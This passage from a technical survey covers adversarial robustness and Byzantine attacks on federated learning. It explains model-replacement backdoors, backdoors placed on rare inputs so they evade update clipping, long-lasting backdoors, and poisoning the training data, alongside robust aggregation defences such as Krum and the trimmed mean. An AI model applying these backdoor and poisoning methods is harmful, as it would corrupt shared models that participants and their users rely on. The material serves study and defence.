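Rando and colleagues consider several replies, including that researchers may have moved on from toy problems to real ones and that newer models seem harder to attack. They answer that this is progress on the average case, whereas security depends on the worst case. The claim that people outperform automated search may be the first to become outdated, because *Claudini* reports that agents have discovered attack algorithms for language models that beat earlier automated methods. Better search would still not settle how to define success.

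### Current scores and the limits of scaling

Scores on the well-defined problem have improved a good deal since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% on CIFAR-10. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench and found a best CIFAR-10 score of 75.28% at the same budget of 8/255, under the stronger AutoAttack. Amini and colleagues set that record in 2024 and also reported the other best scores below.

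| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean-accuracy gap to the same architecture with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.28% | 53.44% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 87.28% | 76.36% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 44.78% | 32.12% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.12% | 46.69% | −8.5 points |

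The means and gaps come from Bunzel, and the gaps include only models whose exact architecture has a published baseline. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR budget, so those two rows aren't directly comparable.

The last increase, from 73.71% to 75.28%, deserves some caution. Amini and colleagues achieved it by modifying the previous leader after training. Their method replaces an internal feature with its average value whenever the two are close, on the theory that such small variations carry little information but an attacker can exploit them. The gradient is zero within that range, so they don't use the method during training. Zero gradients also misled testers in the rounding example. AutoAttack's gradient-free component offers some protection against a false result, but an attack that ignores the replacement step when computing gradients is a more informative test.

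Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether scale alone could close the remaining gap. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted the loss under attack as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E',$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $B'$ and $E'$ depend on image quality. The fit helped them reach 74%, three points above the previous best. But even with unlimited parameters and perfect data, the term $E'$ remains, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their own best model used about $10^{21}$, so this extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude and is a rough guide at best.

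They also showed people the images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimate that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their original label, for example because a picture of a horse no longer looks like one. Those images break the condition $C^*(x') = C^*(x)$, so they aren't adversarial examples. If the estimate is right, a perfect score at 8/255 is impossible, and the best current model is about 15 points short of human performance instead of 25.

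Later work is broadly consistent with gains from scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises findings that larger models generally do better under AutoAttack on ImageNet and that better synthetic data makes adversarial training more efficient.

### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

The argument that robustness must reduce clean accuracy rests on three premises. The first is that real datasets contain non-robust features, which predict the class until an attacker reverses them. The second is that a robust classifier has to ignore these features, and the third is that the remaining features predict the class less well. The earlier example with two measurements satisfies all three. Adversarial training would give the second measurement a weight of zero, since the attacker can shift it by more than the class does, and the classifier would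 lose some clean accuracy but become much more robust.

Ilyas and colleagues' experiments support the first premise for images, and the second follows if the budget is large enough to reverse the feature. Whether the third holds depends on the data. Bunzel's figures are consistent with it, since robust models have lower clean accuracy on average in every comparison he makes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% correctly. That difference overstates how much robust training lowers accuracy, because the two models differ in architecture as well as training. The gaps in the table above are a better estimate.

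Two models are exceptions: one beats its ordinary baseline by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 ($\ell_2$) and the other by 0.39 points on ImageNet, but neither result is strong evidence. The CIFAR-10 baseline comes from a related architecture, and for ImageNet baselines taken from torchvision, a standard library, Bunzel used the original training recipe instead of the improved one.

A better objection is that clean and robust accuracy have risen together. Today's most robust model has a clean accuracy six points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network and is far more robust. More data, larger networks and better training improved both, so the trade-off at any given time partly reflects the methods available. People also classify images accurately and resist most of these perturbations, which suggests that the remaining features are enough for accurate classification if a network can learn to use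 them. The evidence indicates that every current method loses some clean accuracy, but it doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable.

Whether robustness is worth the loss in accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. If an attack always fools the 99.5% model, the robust 93.6% model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the inputs. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.08%. Both thresholds assume that attackers keep their changes within 8/255, so they don't apply to a phisher who crops a logo.

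## What a Byzantine client can do to an average

The attacks described so far do not change the classifier's parameters. In federated learning, a dishonest client can change them, because the server builds each new model from what its clients send. The aggregation rule determines how far one client can move the model, and a plain average sets no limit.

### From generals to clients

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals camped around a city who must agree on a plan but can communicate only by messenger. Loyal generals follow an agreed procedure, while traitors "may do anything they wish". The generals stand for computers, and the traitors for faulty components that can send conflicting information to different parts of a system. In a note on the paper, Lamport recalls that he wrote it mainly to give the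 problem its new name, after a colleague pointed out that his first choice, Albanian generals, might offend Albanians.

Lamport and colleagues prove that if the generals can't sign their messages, the loyal ones can be sure of agreeing only when they make up more than two-thirds of the total. A traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat, and when those two compare the messages they received, neither can tell who lied. Federated learning avoids this difficulty because every client reports to the same server. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues assume the server is reliable and ask how it should combine the vectors it receives.

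In the model used by Blanchard and colleagues, $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine, meaning that they may send any vector. This covers clients that stall, miscalculate, have a biased sample of the data or are controlled by an attacker. If a client sends nothing, the server treats its vector as zero. For the worst case, Blanchard and colleagues assume that the Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, see every honest vector before choosing their own, and work together. No real attacker is likely to have all of these advantages, but a rule that withstands this attacker also withstands any weaker one, as well as ordinary software bugs.

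### One client can choose the average

Suppose the server combines the updates with any fixed set of non-zero weights $\lambda_i$:

$$F(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \Delta_i.$$

Client $n$ is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i \Delta_i\Big).$$

When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other terms, the honest contributions cancel and $F = U$. Blanchard and colleagues use this calculation to prove that no linear rule tolerates even one Byzantine client.

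For example, suppose nine clients each send 1, and the tenth wants the mean to be $-1$. The ten numbers must add up to $-10$, so it sends $-10 - 9 = -19$. The model then moves as far as it would have if all ten clients had sent 1, but in the opposite direction. With 999 honest clients, the attacker would have to send $-1{,}999$, which is no harder.

Changing the weights doesn't help unless the server gives the Byzantine client a weight of zero, which requires knowing which client to exclude. Weighting clients by dataset size can make matters worse, because an attacker could exaggerate how much data it holds. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) uses an unweighted average in its experiments for this reason.

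The formula uses the honest updates, which a real client can't see, but an estimate works nearly as well. If the attacker assumes the other nine will send 1 and they actually send 0.9, the mean is $-1.09$ instead of $-1$. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, describe a simple way to estimate the honest updates. The attacker compares the shared model before and after a round, divides the change by the learning rate and subtracts its own contribution, which leaves the sum of the other clients' gradients. It then assumes they will send much the same in the next round.

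A test of this attack used handwritten digits, with ten honest users holding 6,000 images each and one attacker. The attacker tried to produce a model that labels every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. The attack succeeded when the training objective let a user send a gradient of any length, and failed when the objective capped that length. To make the estimate, the attacker must take part in consecutive rounds, which a hospital in a small consortium would do but a phone almost never would.

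### Why no rule works at one half

Non-linear rules can do better. The median of the ten numbers above is still 1, and as long as $n > 2f$, the median lies between two values that honest clients sent. No rule can guarantee this once half the clients are Byzantine.

To see why, suppose that five clients send 0 and five send 1. A robust rule should stay close to the honest average, and when the honest clients all send the same number, it should return that number. If the clients sending 0 are honest and the others are attackers, it should return 0. If the roles are reversed, it should return 1. But the server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule that uses only those numbers must return the same answer, which will be wrong in at least one case. Lamport and colleagues use the same kind of argument for a lieutenant who receives identical messages in two situations that call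 for different orders.

The argument extends to $f > n/2$. Let $n - f$ clients send 0, another $n - f$ send 1, and the remaining $2f - n$ send anything. The last group is Byzantine in both worlds, so each world has exactly $f$ attackers. Farhadkhani and colleagues state the corresponding result for learning from poisoned data, that no algorithm is robust when $f \ge n/2$. They call an algorithm robust if its squared error is at most a constant times the largest squared disagreement between honest users, plus a term that shrinks as those users supply more data.

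The limit depends on the server having no other information. A server with a few trusted examples could test both candidate models on them and might tell the two worlds apart.

### Ruining a model or taking it over

An untargeted attacker wants the model to fail at its main task, and against a plain average, a small share of false gradients is enough. In CIFAR-10 experiments in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), false gradients that made up 1% of each batch kept accuracy at about 10%, the level of random guessing. A backdoor is harder to detect, partly because the defender usually doesn't know the attacker's goal, as Sun, Kairouz and colleagues point out in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019).

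Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor in a single round in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). The attacker starts from the current model $w_t$ and trains it on ordinary examples mixed with backdoor examples, such as green cars labelled "bird". The ordinary examples preserve the model's accuracy on everything else. A low learning rate keeps the resulting model $X$ close to $w_t$.

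The attacker then has to get $X$ through the average. In their version of federated averaging, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta_s}{N} \sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_k,$$

where $N$ is the total number of participants and $\eta_s$ is the server's own learning rate. The attacker sends

$$\Delta = \gamma\,(X - w_t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{N}{\eta_s}.$$

The server's factor $\eta_s/N$ cancels $\gamma$, so the new model is $X$ plus the honest clients' contributions. Once training has nearly converged, those contributions mostly cancel out, and the new model is approximately $X$. This attack, called model replacement, doesn't require knowledge of the honest updates, unlike the exact formula for linear rules.

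In both main experiments, $\gamma$ was 100. Image classification had 100 participants and $\eta_s = 1$, and word prediction had about 80,000 participants and $\eta_s = 800$. With this $\gamma$, if a parameter is 0.50 in the current global model and 0.53 in the backdoored model, the attacker sends a change of 3.00. An attacker who doesn't know $N$ or $\eta_s$ can raise $\gamma$ from round to round and check whether the backdoor appears. A $\gamma$ too small to replace the model completely can still give the attacker good results.

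One attacker taking part in one round raised backdoor accuracy (the share of trigger inputs that receive the attacker's chosen answer) to almost 100% without affecting the main task. Backdoor accuracy then declined gradually. Backdoors triggered by a phrase that honest users also type faded sooner than those triggered by an unusual one. The image test was narrow because it used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs that the attacker had not trained on.

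Scaling isn't always so effective. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying the malicious models' weights by 5 or 10 raised the backdoor's success rate only slightly and reduced the model's accuracy.

### Do these backdoors survive in practice?

Model replacement produces an enormous update, so the obvious defence is to limit the length of updates. Sun and colleagues, three of whom worked at Google, tested norm clipping, in which the server shortens any update longer than a threshold $M$:

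$$\Delta_k \;\leftarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1, \; \|\Delta_k\|_2 / M\right)}.$$

Clipping with $M = 2$ changes the $-19$ in the earlier example to $-2$, so the mean is $0.7$ instead of $-1$. The attacker in this example can shrink the update but can't reverse its direction. Clipping is not a linear rule, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply to it.

"Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?" used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The backdoor made the model read 7s written by certain people as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had mostly ruled out by giving all such examples to the attacker. The attacker also knew $M$, the limit on the norm of an update, and trained its model so that the update would stay within that limit after scaling.

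About 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds. Clipping updates to a norm of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, even with an attacker in every round. Clipping to 5 did not stop it, but combining that with a little Gaussian noise reduced the attack's success. Even without a defence, the attack became much less effective when attackers controlled under 1% of the clients. The researchers concluded that the attack needs many attackers to be reasonably successful.

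*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeats these tests and extends them to text. On handwritten digits from EMNIST, backdoor accuracy was about 88% without a defence and 16% with clipping at 5 plus noise. On Reddit comments, clipping alone at 10 left it between 60% and 70%, though the results don't show whether a lower threshold would have worked better. A defence that works on handwritten digits therefore won't necessarily work on other tasks.

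In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) argued that Sun and colleagues had tested the wrong backdoors. If honest clients hold the trigger inputs with correct labels, their training keeps erasing the backdoor. An attacker should instead choose inputs from the tail of the data distribution, which are realistic but so rare that hardly any other client has them. One backdoor made a CIFAR-10 classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Another used 7s from old Swedish church records, and a third made a classifier label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

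To get past clipping, the attacker trains with projected gradient descent, which evasion attacks use to keep an image within its budget. Here the attacker updates the model's parameters and repeatedly projects them back to within a distance $\delta$ of $w_t$. When the attack ran every tenth round, carefully tuned versions got past all five defences tested, including clipping, added noise and Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours. Enough noise did suppress the backdoor but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The attack weakened as honest clients received more of the rare examples, but remained fairly strong when they held half of them.

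Wang and colleagues also prove a link between backdoors and adversarial examples. If small input changes can make a network give the attacker's chosen answers, then, under certain conditions, a small change to its weights can produce the same answers on the unaltered inputs. The weight change reproduces the effect of the input changes inside the network and leaves answers on the other examples unchanged. They conclude that ruling out backdoors is at least as hard as ruling out adversarial examples. The proof requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples in the combined dataset, which is demanding when the dataset is large. It also shows only that backdoored weights exist near the original ones, not that a client can move the average to them.

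A backdoor also has to last. A phone may take part once and never again, and every later round of honest training can undo its work. Wen and colleagues made the attacker plan for this. Instead of choosing the update that works best immediately, the attacker simulates the next $k$ rounds, using its own data to stand in for other people's. If $\theta_i$ is the model after $i$ simulated rounds, the attacker picks the submission $\theta_{\text{mal}}$ that minimises

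$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}\big(\theta_i(\theta_{\text{mal}})\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}\big(\theta_i(\theta_{\text{mal}})\big)\Big].$$

This favours changes to parameters that honest training is unlikely to overwrite. In one test with norm clipping, the attacker made 100 of the run's about 20,000 contributions, at random during the first 500 rounds. At the end of training, long after the last attack, backdoor accuracy was 60%, compared with 20% for the earlier method. The gain varied by task. When the attacker took part in consecutive rounds, average backdoor accuracy after the first attack rose from 12% to 29% on Reddit text, but only from 65% to 67% on CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data.

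These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Clipping stops one client from replacing the model in a single round, and Wen and colleagues report that industrial systems widely use it. But clipping doesn't stop a patient attacker from changing the model's behaviour on inputs that no other client has. Such a backdoor can still be useful, because the attacker can choose a trigger that doesn't occur naturally and then supply it, for example by wearing an unusual hat.

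The number of attackers is a bigger obstacle for systems that run on phones. Wang and colleagues' attacks needed between 0.5% and 1% of the clients to be malicious. Sun and colleagues consider ten million or more devices realistic for such a system, and 1% of ten million is 100,000 phones. In a consortium of ten banks, a single dishonest member is 10% of the clients. All of these experiments were simulations, so they show what the algorithms permit but not how often anyone has carried out such attacks.

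### False updates and false data

A client can run the training software unmodified and still send a misleading update by feeding it false data. Bouaziz and colleagues note that researchers had argued false gradients do more harm than false data, because a client that makes up its own gradient can send anything.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, a backdoor attacker using model replacement with 1% of the participants did as well as one poisoning data with 20%. For word prediction, eight compromised participants out of 80,000 were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy. Poisoning data would take 400 according to their introduction, but 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000, according to their results section. False updates have a large advantage on either figure, but much of it comes from the scaling factor, which norm clipping limits.

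Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that in one setting the advantage disappears. They study personalised federated learning, in which each user $k$ keeps a local model $\theta_k$ and the server maintains a shared model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_k \mathcal{L}_k(\theta_k, D_k) + \lambda \sum_k \|\rho - \theta_k\|_2^2,$$

so each local model fits its user's data $D_k$ while staying close to the shared one. Their theorem concerns an attacker who wants the shared model to reach a particular target. If false gradients that settle down to a fixed value can bring it there, then some false dataset can bring it as close to the target as the attacker likes. The converse also holds.

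The proof converts a gradient attack into a data-poisoning attack in two steps. The first step takes the gradient that the attacker ends up sending and finds the local model for which an honest client would send it. The second step invents enough data fitting that model for ordinary training to recover it. In the example with ten clients, suppose that each client fits a straight line through the origin and that nine of them have plenty of data with a slope of 1. With this objective, the shared slope approaches the average of the ten local slopes. The tenth client fabricates many points along a line with a slope of $-19$. Its software fits them faithfully, and the shared slope ends up close to $-1$.

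The theorem assumes that the losses are convex, that the learning rate is constant, and that a user with enough data always recovers the model that generated the data. Linear and logistic regression meet the last condition. Deep networks generally don't, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so different sets of parameters could have generated the same data. The result can still apply to a network's final layer if the other layers are fixed.

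It also shows only which outcomes the attacker can reach, not how much data that takes. In linear regression a single false data point is enough, but its values grow with the number of users and would look absurd. If the attacker uses points of normal size, the number needed grows with the square of the number of users. For handwritten digits, the attack succeeded with 2,000 well-chosen images against 60,000 honest ones.

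Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether anything similar holds for neural networks. At every training step, their attacker computes a harmful gradient, then searches for images whose true gradient is as close to it as possible. An exact match is often impossible because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values and the network has far more parameters. The attacker knows the current weights and has a separate sample of similar data, but doesn't see the honest batch.

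With ordinary SGD and plain averaging, poisoned images making up 1% of each batch caused training to collapse in three of four runs. These images imitated a false gradient that differs only moderately from the honest ones. Images that imitated two cruder attacks slowed training slightly at most, although the false gradients themselves were equally destructive in all three cases. With Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, none of the three kinds of poisoned image made the model useless. Poisoning a fifth of each batch lowered the best accuracy from 67.1% to between 61.2% and 62.5%, depending on the attack, and training took several times as long to reach it.

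In this experiment, false gradients were more powerful than false data, but false data could sometimes do the same damage. The attacker had an unusual advantage because it could make new images at every step using the current weights. Someone who poisons a dataset once, before training begins, can't do that. A federated client comes closer, because it receives the current model in each round it joins.

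The comparison matters for defences that check a client's work. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a client with false data can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it computed everything correctly. Requiring such a proof would expose a client that sent $-19$ without using any data, but not one that had invented data points to produce that value.

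## Robust aggregation rules and their guarantees

A robust aggregation rule discards or gives less weight to some client updates so that $f$ Byzantine clients cannot control the result. Because the server doesn't know which clients are Byzantine, it also loses some information from honest ones. The rules below differ in how they limit that loss, and for several years researchers had no common measure for comparing them.

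### Medians and trimmed means

Suppose seven clients send updates for a model with one parameter. Five are honest and send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Two are Byzantine and both send $-10$. The mean of the honest updates is 1.0, but the mean of all seven is $-2.14$, which moves the model in the wrong direction.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the values for each parameter and takes the middle one. Here that is the fourth of seven, 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 if the attackers had sent minus ten million. The rule works for any $f$ below $n/2$, which is the limit for every rule. With $d$ parameters, it takes time proportional to $dn$, as the mean does.

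The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes the $f$ smallest and $f$ largest values of each parameter and averages the rest. If the values for one parameter, sorted from smallest to largest, are $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_n$, the result is

$$\frac{v_{f+1} + v_{f+2} + \dots + v_{n-f}}{n-2f}.$$

In the example, the trimmed mean removes both values of $-10$ along with 1.2 and 1.4, and the remaining three average 0.8. The server has to cut from both ends because an attack could come from either side. An attacker can avoid the cut by sending a moderate value, but such a value shifts the average only a little. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that each surviving attacker value can be paired with a discarded honest value at least as far from the honest mean.

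Unlike the median, the trimmed mean needs a value for $f$, which the server can only guess. With $f$ set to 1 in the example, one $-10$ remains after trimming and the result is $-1.28$.

Both rules treat each parameter separately. The geometric median treats each update as a single point and returns the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n) \in \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|y - x_i\|_2.$$

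The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so a client's influence grows with the distance of its update. The geometric median minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so a client has the same influence at any distance. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, again 0.9. With more parameters, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median can differ. If three clients send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, the coordinate-wise median is zero everywhere, while the geometric median is a third in each coordinate, the same as the mean. The geometric median has no general formula, so servers approximate it. Allouah and colleagues list a method whose computation grows as $dn + d/\varepsilon^2$ for an approximation error of $\varepsilon$.

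### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Another approach is to choose one of the updates the server received. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can defeat the obvious rule, which is to choose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose one attacker in the example sends $-100$ and the other sends $-15.83$, which is the mean of the resulting seven values. The update closest to the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server chooses $-15.83$.

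The server could instead examine every subset of $n-f$ updates and average the one with the smallest diameter, which is the distance between the two members furthest apart. This method, called minimum diameter averaging, gives 1.0 in the example after checking 21 subsets. With 100 clients and $f = 10$, there are about 17 trillion subsets to check.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a compromise that takes less computation. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours (three neighbours with seven clients and $f=2$). It then chooses the update with the lowest total.

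| Update | Three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.21 |
| 1.2 | 1.0, 1.4, 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 1.4 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.45 |
| $-10$ (each) | $-10$, 0.5, 0.9 | 229.06 |

Krum returns 1.2. The two attackers' updates are at distance zero from each other, but Krum scores each update by its distances to its three nearest neighbours, and each attacker has only one accomplice. In general, at least $n-2f-1$ of an attacker's neighbours must be honest, so an attacker can get a low score only by staying close to honest updates.

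Blanchard and colleagues prove their result for $2f + 2 < n$ and leave open whether that limit is necessary. The example only just satisfies it. A later version works for any $f$ below $n/2$. It counts one more neighbour, which changes the order of the leading scores in the example, so it picks 1.0 instead of 1.2. Krum compares every pair of updates, so its running time grows as $dn^2$. There are 21 pairs with seven clients and about 12.5 million in a round with 5,000 phones.

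Krum returns one client's update, which wastes the work of all the other honest clients. Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = 5$ in the example, it averages exactly the five honest updates and returns 1.0. Blanchard and colleagues had analysed a different way to choose $m$ updates, which runs Krum repeatedly and removes the selected update each time. This takes $m$ times as much computation and requires $n - m > 2f + 2$, which no $m$ satisfies in the example. The method now called Multi-Krum avoids the extra computation by scoring the updates only once.

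A distance-based rule can accept an update that makes a large change to a single parameter. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the Euclidean distance between them is 10. An attacker can stay within a similar distance while changing one parameter by several units. Bulyan, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed in 2018, adds a second stage to limit such changes. The server first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median. With eleven clients and $f=2$, it selects seven updates and averages three values per parameter. Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f+3$, so it tolerates just under a quarter of clients being malicious and cannot be used in the seven-client example.

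| Rule | Byzantine clients tolerated | Cost grows as | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | $dn$ | $-2.14$ |
| Coordinate-wise median | $f < n/2$ | $dn$ | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | $f < n/2$ | $dn \log n$ | 0.8 |
| Geometric median | $f < n/2$ | $dn + d/\varepsilon^2$ | 0.9 |
| Krum (2017) | $f < (n-2)/2$ | $dn^2$ | 1.2 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=5$ | $f < n/2$ with the extra neighbour | $dn^2$ | 1.0 |
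| Bulyan with Krum | $f \le (n-3)/4$ | $dn^2$, if the server reuses the distances | Needs 11 clients |

The example makes Multi-Krum look better than it is, because the attackers are easy to spot and $m$ equals the true number of honest clients. A fair comparison of the rules needs a guarantee that holds for every possible set of updates.

### From an angle to an error

Blanchard and colleagues asked whether training still moves downhill on average. They assume that each honest update is an independent draw from the same distribution, whose mean is the true gradient $g$. A rule $F$ is $(\alpha, f)$-resilient, for an angle $\alpha$ between 0 and 90 degrees, if whatever the $f$ Byzantine clients send,

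$$\langle \mathbb{E}[F],\, g\rangle \ge (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 > 0.$$

So the average output must point in broadly the same direction as $g$. The definition also requires the second, third and fourth moments of $\|F\|$ to stay within limits set by the honest updates, so that occasional huge outputs cannot disrupt training.

For Krum, they prove this property when $2f+2<n$ and the noise is small enough. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of an honest update, measured as a distance from $g$. The angle satisfies

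$$\sin\alpha = \frac{\eta\, s}{\|g\|}, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)},$$

and the theorem applies only if this ratio is below 1. For $n=7$ and $f=2$, $\eta$ is 7.35, so the gradient has to be more than seven times the noise. The honest updates in the example average 1.0 and have a standard deviation of about 0.30. If these figures stand in for $g$ and $s$, the ratio is 2.2, and the theorem guarantees nothing even though Krum gave a reasonable answer. Each client would need batches about five times larger to bring the ratio below 1.

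Larger batches only delay the point at which the condition fails, because the gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum, while the noise generally doesn't. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem as showing that the model reaches a nearly flat region, where the gradient is small compared with $\eta s$. Attackers can exploit the noise inside that region.

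The definition has two further drawbacks. It assumes that honest clients draw from the same distribution, which fails when their data differ. It also makes rules hard to compare, because $\alpha$ depends on the noise and the gradient as well as on the rule. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, complained that papers in the field relied on different assumptions, many of them unrealistic. They proposed a test that involves no probability at all. For every set $S$ of $n-f$ updates, the output must satisfy

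$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S\| \le \lambda \max_{i,j\in S}\|x_i - x_j\|,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the mean of the updates in $S$. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the better the rule. The test covers every $S$ because any set of $n-f$ clients might be the honest ones.

However, one unusual honest client can determine the whole right-hand side. If 99 honest clients send 0 and one sends 1, the largest distance is 1 although the standard deviation is only about 0.1. Allouah and colleagues replaced the largest distance with the variance. A rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for all inputs and every set $S$ of size $n-f$,

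$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2.$$

In the seven-client example, the variance of the honest updates is 0.092. The median differs from the honest mean by 0.1, so its squared error is 0.01, or 0.11 times the variance. The ratio of squared error to variance is 0.43 for both the trimmed mean and Krum, 0 for Multi-Krum, and 107 for the plain mean.

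The definition of $\kappa$ also covers the case where the clients sending $-10$ are honest and those sending 1.2 and 1.4 are the attackers, so these ratios alone don't determine $\kappa$. In that case, the honest mean would be $-3.52$ and the variance 28.0. The median's error would be 4.42, giving a ratio of 0.70. Because $\kappa$ must bound the ratio in both cases, it is at least 0.70 for the median when $n=7$ and $f=2$.

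This definition replaced the angle condition as the usual standard because it applies to any honest updates, however different, and $\kappa$ measures the rule independently of the training data. It can also be used directly in a convergence theorem.

### The limit for every rule

No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose that $n-f$ clients send 0 and $f$ clients send 1. If the clients sending 0 are the honest ones, the honest variance is zero, so the definition allows no error and the rule must return 0. But the honest set might instead consist of the $f$ clients sending 1 and $n-2f$ of those sending 0. Its mean is then $f/(n-f)$ and its variance is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$. Since the rule returned 0, the ratio of squared error to variance is

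$$\frac{f^2/(n-f)^2}{f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2} = \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

Farhadkhani and colleagues used the same arrangement of zeros and ones to find the smallest possible $\lambda$. For ten clients, the bound on $\kappa$ is 0.125 with one attacker, 0.33 with two, 0.75 with three and 2 with four.

Allouah and colleagues connect $\kappa$ to training through a simple algorithm. In each of $T$ rounds, every honest client sends the gradient on its whole dataset, the server combines the gradients with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, and the model takes a step against the result. At the end, the server keeps the model whose combined gradient was smallest. Let $\mathcal{L}_H$ be the average loss of the honest clients, and suppose that the variance of their gradients never exceeds $G^2$. With a suitable learning rate, the final model $\hat\theta$ satisfies

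$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta)\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{T}.$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible honest loss, and $L$ limits how fast the gradients can change. More rounds shrink the second term toward zero but leave the first unchanged, because the aggregate can be wrong by as much as $\sqrt{\kappa}\,G$ in every round. Once the true gradient is no larger than that, the error can cancel it and progress can stop.

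With ten clients, even a rule that reached the lower bound on $\kappa$ would leave a first term of $1.33G^2$ for two attackers and $8G^2$ for four. With four attackers, the theorem allows a final gradient 2.8 times as large as $G$, the typical difference between honest clients. This is only an upper bound, so the final gradient may well be smaller. But Karimireddy and colleagues proved that some error is unavoidable, since no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below a constant times $(f/n)G^2$.

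If honest clients all have the same data, $G$ is zero, and any rule with a finite $\kappa$ lets this algorithm approach a point where the gradient vanishes. That result depends on clients using their whole dataset for each update. Clients that train on random batches send different updates even when their data are identical, and attackers can exploit those differences too.

When attackers are rare, the trimmed mean has a clear theoretical advantage. Allouah and colleagues prove that it is robust with

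$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right),$$

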